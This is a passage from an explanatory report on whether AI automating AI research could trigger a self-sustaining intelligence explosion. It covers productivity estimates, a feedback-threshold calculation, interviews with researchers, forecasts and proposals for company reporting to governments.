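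| Gain in productivity from using AI | 1.4- to 2-fold | Self-assessed by technical workers in a METR survey |
| How often AI made better research decisions than people | 50% for models released in 2025, 64% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 | Reported by Anthropic |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing used to run AI for coding | 100-fold increase in six months | Reported by OpenAI in July 2026 |

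These figures are good evidence that AI's role in research grew very quickly in 2026, but they don't show that research became several times faster. If AI now did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. This calculation leaves out any useful extra work AI does that companies would never have given to people, but it shows how AI's share of the work can rise steeply while research speeds up only modestly.

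The lines-of-code figure has the opposite problem, because it can grow without research getting much faster. AI makes code easier to produce, so engineers may produce more of it for each useful result. OpenAI's 100-fold increase measures how much AI labour the company uses, not what that labour achieves. The increase suggests that OpenAI finds the labour valuable, but the labour is also an additional research input that someone has to pay for.

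People are also poor judges of their own productivity gains, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. A 2025 study by Joel Becker and colleagues found that the AI tools available early that year made experienced open-source developers less productive. Surveys since then suggest a clear improvement, even if their exact numbers are wrong.

AI systems working without human help have had mixed results in tests. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent systems generally beat people who spend 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but still fail most complex debugging problems. Chan and colleagues also note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

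### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues make the most direct attempt to separate feedback from growth that companies buy. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if staff, hardware and all other outside inputs stopped growing. This requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability per unit of software efficiency > 1

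The return to research, r, covers all research inputs together. It is 1 on the assumption that software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Capability is measured in ECI points, and the regression estimate is that a 1% gain in software efficiency adds 0.065 points.

For the loop to sustain itself, one more point on the index must increase research effort by at least 15%. A 1% rise in research effort eventually makes software 1% more efficient, which adds 0.065 points. At 15% per point, this raises research effort by another 1%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

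Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual productivity gain since the launch of Claude Code. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code. If AI was no help at the start and quadrupled productivity by the end, each point added about 9%. An average of 15% per point would have required an almost twelvefold gain over the period.

A gain of 9% per point makes the product of the three quantities 0.56. Feedback this strong couldn't sustain an acceleration, but it would amplify gains in software efficiency. In this model, each round of feedback adds 56% as much as the one before, so an increase in research effort that raised efficiency by 1% on its own would eventually raise it by about 2.3%. With the twofold gain at the top of METR's survey, the product would be 0.28.

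The 9% figure is probably too high as an average for the period. Besides the problems with self-assessment, the fourfold gain applies to engineers' tasks, while research also needs experiments. The staff who reported the gain were also using a different model, Claude Mythos Preview.

But an average over the whole period may understate the gain per point in its final months. Cunningham and colleagues expect that gain to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If productivity had risen only 1.4-fold by the halfway point, the other eight points would have added 13% each, close to the threshold.

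The 15% threshold is also uncertain. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Epoch's newer estimate has it, and research effort still triples, the return to research is 2.1 rather than 1. The threshold then falls to about 7% per point, and a gain of 9% would be enough. But OpenAI's 100-fold increase in AI for coding suggests that research effort may now be growing much more than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold again.

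It therefore seems that the best available calculation puts the feedback below the self-sustaining level, but that no one has shown it is actually that low. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists behind the calculation, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, call it "very loose". They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

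The result also applies to research that people and AI do together. Full automation would remove the human part, which might raise the feedback sharply, but a shortage of experiments might limit it. So neither today's value of 0.56 nor today's growth rate is an estimate of r after full automation.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be limited to certain abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. AI could get rapidly better at speeding up training code, and this could lead to still faster code, without AI becoming much better at work where results are hard to check. So far the broader effects are small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment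 over the previous three years.

They also warn that AI systems optimising an algorithm on their own may quickly run into diminishing returns, as many people have noticed informally. A company could then see impressive early gains on each new problem but make only steady progress overall.

### What AI researchers think

The argument from past growth is popular among people who have seen that growth firsthand. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

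Only two of the 25 people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Sixteen expressed doubts about explosive growth because of technical constraints, and twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so at least eleven did both. Someone can consistently hold both views if they think even a limited burst of growth could be dangerous.

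Researchers at the AI companies mostly saw a clear path from current systems to automated research, through the kind of improvements they were already making. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Eleven interviewees mentioned computing power as a possible constraint, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty would be telling good ideas from bad ones.

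One former employee of a leading company said the insiders were confident because they had watched AI improve year after year while the arguments that it would stall turned out to be wrong. This is a reasonable point against people who keep predicting that progress is about to stop. It is much weaker evidence about diminishing returns on fixed hardware, because the companies were adding staff and chips throughout those years.

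Both groups' opinions may be biased. Interviewees said believers in rapid progress tend to leave universities for AI companies, which have financial reasons to exaggerate. They also said academics win respect by being critical and risk ridicule if they take an intelligence explosion seriously. The sample is also small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and 25 took part, ten of whom came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations.

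The interviews also took place before most of the 2026 developments listed in the table of company reports. Opinions may have shifted since, particularly about whether AI can do research without close supervision.

Forecasters in a METR study from August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, doubted that a large acceleration would come soon. The median expert gave a 20% chance that effective computation would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60%. These forecasts are compatible, because AI could build its successor without tripling the pace of progress.

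### What better evidence would look like

The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors from both sides of this divide, including the academic AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Clark. They conclude that the evidence is preliminary but consistent with an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. They agree with Cunningham and colleagues that the productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the level this would require, but think newer systems are probably getting close.

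Chan and colleagues say the evidence suggests that diminishing returns would not prevent an explosion, though they note that this evidence depends on limited data and simple models. Their appendix gives good reasons for more doubt. In it, they describe the main ways in which estimates of r could be too high or too low, and add that economists have tested the underlying equations only on growth of a few per cent a year. Davidson and Eth, whose work supports the more explosive view, co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent check on that view.

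Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making AI companies report standard measurements to officials and outside auditors. They ask for better estimates of r and of how much computing power, data, long training runs and hard-to-automate tasks slow research, to help judge whether an explosion is likely. They also ask for AI's share of research contributions and the speed of software progress, which could help detect an explosion as it starts. Because a company could automate most of its research without outsiders knowing, they want reports on how companies supervise AI researchers and on any incidents. Some companies already publish such figures voluntarily, but coverage is uneven.

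The most useful data may be a breakdown of research spending into staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AIs that do research. Without it, nobody can calculate how fast total research effort is growing, or therefore tell whether progress comes from good returns on research or from a bigger budget. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI for research.

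They also suggest a cheap way to estimate how badly a shortage of experiments would limit AI researchers. Companies could ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. If twice the staff would barely help, a huge AI workforce on the same hardware might not help much either. Managers' guesses can't replace an experiment, but they would at least concern a situation close to the one that matters.

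The best way to measure the feedback itself would be a randomised trial in which some researchers use a slightly better AI system than others. This would directly show how much research one more point of capability adds. Companies would need to repeat the trial with each generation of AI, because the gain per point may be changing quickly. Ord also says that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for main training runs and later reinforcement learning.

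Chan and colleagues argue that governments should prepare in advance, because an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking. Collecting data before full automation would also help scientifically, by providing a baseline for the initial speed-up. Without that baseline, it would be hard to tell a burst from faster progress due to a company buying more chips.
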